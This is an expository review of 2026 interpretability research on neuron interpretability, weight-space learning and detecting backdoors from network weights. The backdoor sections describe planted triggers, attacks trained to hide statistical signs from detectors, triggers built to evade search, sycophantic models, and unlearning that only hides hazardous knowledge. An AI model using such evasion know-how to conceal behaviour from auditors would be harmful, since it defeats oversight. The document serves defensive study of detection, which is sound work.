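SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition are all based on the assumption that a network's own neurons are the wrong units. The evidence for this was strong in 2023. In one small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata cites both results and argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion. He started the OpenAI project and co-wrote *Visualizing Weights*. He now works at Goodfire, the company behind the latest parameter decomposition.

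Cammarata's October 2026 essay returns to InceptionV1. One of the network's neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became a standard example of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were.

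He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He attributes many odd combinations to gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls these audits preliminary and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a single job. This is a serious weakness, because someone searching for a connection can see one in almost any list of topics.

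*Media Monitor* reports two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

The companion paper is more careful. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in those MLPs on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested what the descriptions could predict:

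- A second model used them to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, counting only its strong activations.
- Agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random passages are an easy comparison because they seldom resemble the subject a neuron responds to. The simulation is better evidence, since it requires predicting activations token by token. The 2.9% difference in loss is larger than it sounds, because in the nGPT comparison described earlier, a 1% difference corresponded to an estimated 20–25% difference in pretraining speed.

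The sparsity result comes from one model, and a reply a few weeks later checked it on 23. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
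| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues used a model in which one MLP processes every token, and they left that MLP untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons that remain from about 8% to 18%. An explanation of one predicted word that lists 286,000 neurons would be of little use even if every neuron had a perfect label, though none of this shows that single neurons are hard to read.

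Other work gives different reasons for studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a password-cracking tool and to the Gospels. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" to the output in both cases, for the tool John the Ripper and for John, the Gospel author.

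Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure doesn't count neurons that could contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Getting a model to forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented related concepts.

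The fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream is a column of the weight matrix, so one can read it without data, but finding out when the neuron is active requires text. Both sides of this dispute name and test their units by running the model, so both depend on the text they choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to the Goodfire work and points out that the field originally aimed to anticipate behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

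The two sides may also each be partly right, but about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained transformer compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She says the residual stream needs the compression more, and that compression in both places would create too much noise. She also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons, whereas with superposition we would expect more. She helped develop that method, and the count comes from a single small model.

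If she is right, readable neurons would solve only part of the problem of reading the weights. The false connection from "IN" to "utions" involves only the residual stream and no MLP neurons. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016. But if 100,000 equally active neurons wrote in random directions, their combined effect on a later neuron would typically be about five times that of one perfectly aligned neuron. Trained neurons don't write in random directions, so the real interference could be smaller or larger. Finding out would require repeating the effectiveness and helpfulness measurements for the connections between neurons in a model of this size.

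Comparing two versions of a model avoids some of this difficulty, because most of the weights stay nearly the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of these training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

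## Training a model to read another model's weights

With all the methods so far, a person has to interpret the eigenvectors, directions or neurons. Another approach is to train a second model on the weights of many networks, along with known facts about each one, so that it can predict the same kinds of facts about new networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing field that treats trained weights as data in this way. The basic difficulty, as in comparing raw weights, is that the order of the neurons is arbitrary, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders.

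### Predicting accuracy

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) tried to predict an image classifier's accuracy without running it on any images. They trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, 30,000 on each of four datasets, with randomly chosen training settings. They summarised each network's 4,970 weights in 56 numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights and of the biases in each of the four layers. They fitted a large set of small decision trees to half of the networks and tested it on the rest.

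The predictions explained between 98.4% and 99.3% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the dataset. Using all 4,970 weights instead of the summary gave slightly worse results, and using only the training settings explained 92–94%. Unterthiner and colleagues used each combination of settings only once, because having near-identical networks in both the training and test sets would have made prediction too easy.

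Part of this success probably comes from spotting failed training runs, since many of the networks did no better than guessing. In one large group of networks, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in all the failures and above 0.1 in all the others. Biases started at zero, so a large one suggests that the network learned something.

Predictions were less accurate for networks trained on a different dataset. The useful measure there is how often the method ranks two networks correctly. It did so 80–90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 64–80% of the time for much larger networks of a different design.

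### Detecting tampering

A harder question is whether someone has planted a backdoor, especially when there is no clean copy of the network for tensor similarity to use. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, built a classifier for this as follows:

1. Collect networks with the same architecture, some clean and some with backdoors, and label them.
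2. If they were all fine-tuned from one public model, subtract that model's weights. Rescale each table of weights by its standard deviation.
3. If they were trained from random weights, sort the numbers within each table.
4. Keep the 25 tables that best separate clean from tampered networks, and then the 1,000 most informative weights.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of tampering.
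6. Test it on networks that played no part in the earlier steps.

Sorting deals with the order of the neurons. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3), at the price of losing where each weight was. The results below are AUC scores, the probability that a random tampered network gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On traffic-sign classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. On question-answering models fine-tuned from public ones, it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81, because there the positions carried useful information. (A bilinear layer would avoid this trade-off, since its interaction matrices are the same for every order of the neurons.)

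Huster and colleagues entered their classifier in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran public contests in finding backdoors. It scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds and 0.52 in a sixth, where the test networks differed from the training networks in both triggers and distribution. It generally needed about 50 training networks per architecture, and it often did poorly in another round that had only about 23.

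The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives similar results for another team's classifier, which used summary statistics of the weights. The classifier's AUC was 0.95 or higher in five of seven rounds, but 0.75 for object detectors and 0.72 for one set of malware detectors. On those malware detectors, its probabilities had an average penalty (cross-entropy) of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

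Detection also became harder as networks grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that large networks have spare capacity, so a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes, but they warn that large and small networks also differ in other ways. Trigger inversion, which runs the network and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the later rounds. Reese and colleagues consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem for either approach.

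### Weight Oracles

These classifiers need examples of tampered networks and return only a probability. *Weight Oracles*, from October 2026, describes a language model trained to answer questions about a network's weights, with no backdoored networks in its training data. The language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, examines one-layer transformers that take four tokens and choose one of ten classes. Each transformer has about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors, which the language model doesn't receive.

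The method gives Qwen the weights as vectors rather than as text. It cuts each matrix into rows of 8 or 16 numbers, and a learned linear map turns each row into a vector the same size as Qwen's token vectors. A second learned vector marks which matrix the row came from. Qwen then processes these vectors together with the question.

The researchers first checked whether Qwen could use weights supplied this way by training it to compute a small network's output. When Qwen had to compute a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The block adds its result to its input, and a classifier that used only that input would also reach 45%, so Qwen had apparently learned to ignore the weights. The researchers then had Qwen do only the matrix multiplications, five for each run of the network, and used ordinary code for the other steps. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. This shows that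 Qwen can multiply by a matrix it receives as input, but the code still put the steps together, which any explanation of the network would have to cover.

In the main experiment, the oracle trained on about 4,400 networks and 17 questions with short answers. The questions included whether the MLP has dead neurons, how concentrated the singular values of an attention matrix are, and whether the weights suggest a shortcut for a particular input. Some of the networks were normal, and others had deliberate faults, such as zeroed neurons, added noise or enlarged attention weights.

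In one of these faults, the network learns to output a fixed class whenever a certain token appears, in any position. *Weight Oracles* classes this fault as benign but acknowledges that it is the nearest thing in training to a backdoor. The test backdoors also use a token to force a fixed answer, so the oracle had been trained on something much closer to them than "absent from training" suggests.

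The test set had 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. The oracle answered 13 questions about each network, and the score measured how much its answers leaned towards suspicious rather than normal ones. The AUC was 0.93 on the simplest attack, averaged over five runs, and 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks. The table compares the oracle with two simple statistics: the overall size of the weights and a combination of measurements of the attention matrices.

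| Attack | Overall size | Attention statistics | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to hide the statistical signs | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in the last position, largely bypassing attention | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| First position, trained 50 times more weakly | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistics do as well as the oracle on the first two attacks and fail on the others. The paper's headline comparison makes the oracle look better than this. It compares the oracle's 0.93 on the simplest attack with 0.75 for the attention statistics, but the table gives them 0.93 on that attack too. If the mixture divided 50 backdoored networks evenly, each row is based on about a dozen of them, and any of these scores could easily be off by 0.1.

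The oracle also raises many false alarms. At the setting where it caught 94% of backdoors, it flagged 20% of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded networks had backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones.

It's also unclear whether the job needs a language model. A linear classifier on Qwen's early-layer activations already reached an AUC of 0.88, and the researchers did not train a smaller model on the same faulty networks for comparison. They also did not test networks of realistic size, and they say feeding in every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

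### Giving a language model the weights as text

A general-purpose language model may be able to read some weights without special training. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what a network was trained to do by reading its raw weights. Without running any code, it named the right game for four game-playing networks and the right shape for three image generators.

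In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) replied that the game task is easy. The networks' inputs are squares on a grid with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", so the first layer's weights show where on the board each kind of object matters. Three lines of code turn these weights into a map, and in the map for Breakout the player appears as a horizontal line at the bottom. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) repeated one of the no-tools examples with a much smaller model.

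Other results in the report involved more than reading weights. The most publicised was an edit to a small language model that raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra wrote Python programs to make the edit and could also run the model on practice problems. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes a failure that matters more for safety. Astra tried four times to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users), and failed each time. Once it could see the models' attention patterns on text, it chose correctly in three out of three attempts, which would happen by luck one time in eight.

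*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested whether such answers come from the weights or from memory. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, printed as text to three decimal places. Claude had no tools, and the prompt did not name the dataset or the classes.

| Network | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
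| Trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| The same, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10 in its usual order | 72% |
| The same, with the weights shuffled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Trained on Japanese characters | MNIST digits | 80% |
| Trained on satellite photographs | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

The reordered network is the best control because it computes the same scores and only their order changes. Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which were the vehicles, but gave them the names that CIFAR-10 normally has in those positions, so it described cars and trucks as animals. Claude interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

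The other controls need more careful interpretation. Shuffling destroys the information any method would need, so the third row mainly shows that Claude falls back on a familiar guess. The preparation of the Japanese characters made their background look more like MNIST's, which may have caused Claude's mistake on that network. The satellite network had no comparable problem. It was 99.6% accurate, but Claude labeled its output for trees "frog".

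But Claude used the weights as well as memory. Given the same prompt and network shape, it described colour photographs for one network and greyscale strokes for the other. It also worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. Some of a network's stored averages start at 1 and keep nine-tenths of their old value at each step. When the new data contribute little, values near 0.9³, or 0.73, point to three steps.

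Most of these results come from single runs with one model, and a tool built on Claude assigned the scores, with no independent second rater. The study never asked Claude to compute a network's output for a given input, which would directly test whether it can follow the computation, though doing that by hand with 125,000 weights may be impossible for anyone. The results show that naming the dataset correctly is weak evidence of understanding, but they don't rule out that a language model with a calculator could trace a network.

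### Why a correct prediction is not yet a mechanism

Huster and colleagues found that a classifier given the size of each weight table in a network separately could tell whether the network was backdoored 64% of the time. The sizes therefore contain some sign of tampering, but the researchers had no good explanation for why. Judging by average size did no better than chance in the networks they checked, though one might expect backdoored networks to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. Unterthiner and colleagues also looked for a simple rule behind their predictions and found no consistent one.

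*Weight Oracles* provides a more direct test by comparing two oracles. The researchers trained the first from scratch. For the second, they took the initial values of two components from the simulation experiment: the maps that turn rows of weights into vectors, and the vectors that mark each matrix. The second oracle did better on the simplest attack but worse overall, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.81 for the first. A way of feeding in weights that had worked for simulating networks was therefore little help in finding backdoors in general. The researchers say that the oracle detects statistical signs that accompany backdoors, not the mechanism.

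This matters most when the network being examined is unlike the training examples, as in the TrojAI round where the linear classifier fell to chance. For large language models, training 50 comparable examples would be very expensive. The examples also need labels. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows which networks have one, but nobody has reliable labels for harmful goals that arose by accident. If the oracle makes a mistake, finding out why requires interpreting a model with 3 billion parameters, over a million times as many as the network it was examining.

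A prediction can be useful before anyone can explain it, provided that someone can check it. The statistical classifier in the TrojAI report processed all the networks of a round in under an hour in six of seven rounds, so it could serve as a fast first pass. Investigators could then run trigger inversion on the networks it flags. If they find an input that makes a network misbehave, they don't need to know how the classifier made its prediction. If they don't find one, the network may still have a backdoor, because some backdoors are designed so that no practical search will find the trigger.

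Predictions about particular components are easier to check and closer to an explanation. In another MIT experiment, Astra had to find which attention heads in three small transformers copy earlier tokens, using Python but without running the models. According to Maier, its list matched the measured heads exactly in all three. Astra used the method that Elhage and colleagues had published for finding such heads, so it was applying a human technique whose reasoning people can follow.
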